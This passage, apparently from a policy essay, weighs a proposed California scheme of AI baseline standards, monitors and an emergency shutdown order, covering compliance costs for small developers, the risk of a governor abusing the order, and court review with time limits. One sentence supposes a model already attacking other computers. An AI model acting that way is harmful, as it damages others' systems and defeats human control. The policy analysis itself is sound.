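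Cost is a stronger objection to the baseline standards than to the monitors, because the standards would apply to all AI companies, including the small ones least able to afford them. California would have to make the standards less demanding for developers whose models pose little danger, or the standards would protect the largest companies from competition.

The emergency shutdown order is the power most open to abuse. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says it would apply to systems that state officials "deem dangerous". At its recent rate of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion if an order stopped all its models for a week, and its customers would lose a service they may rely on for urgent work. A governor could also threaten a critic with an order. Anthropic feared this kind of abuse when it defended a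 role for the courts in its draft bill.

Requiring a court's permission first would prevent some abuse, but getting it could take too long if a model were already attacking other computers. California could copy the time limits and quick hearing in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and require officials to publish their reasons once the danger had passed.
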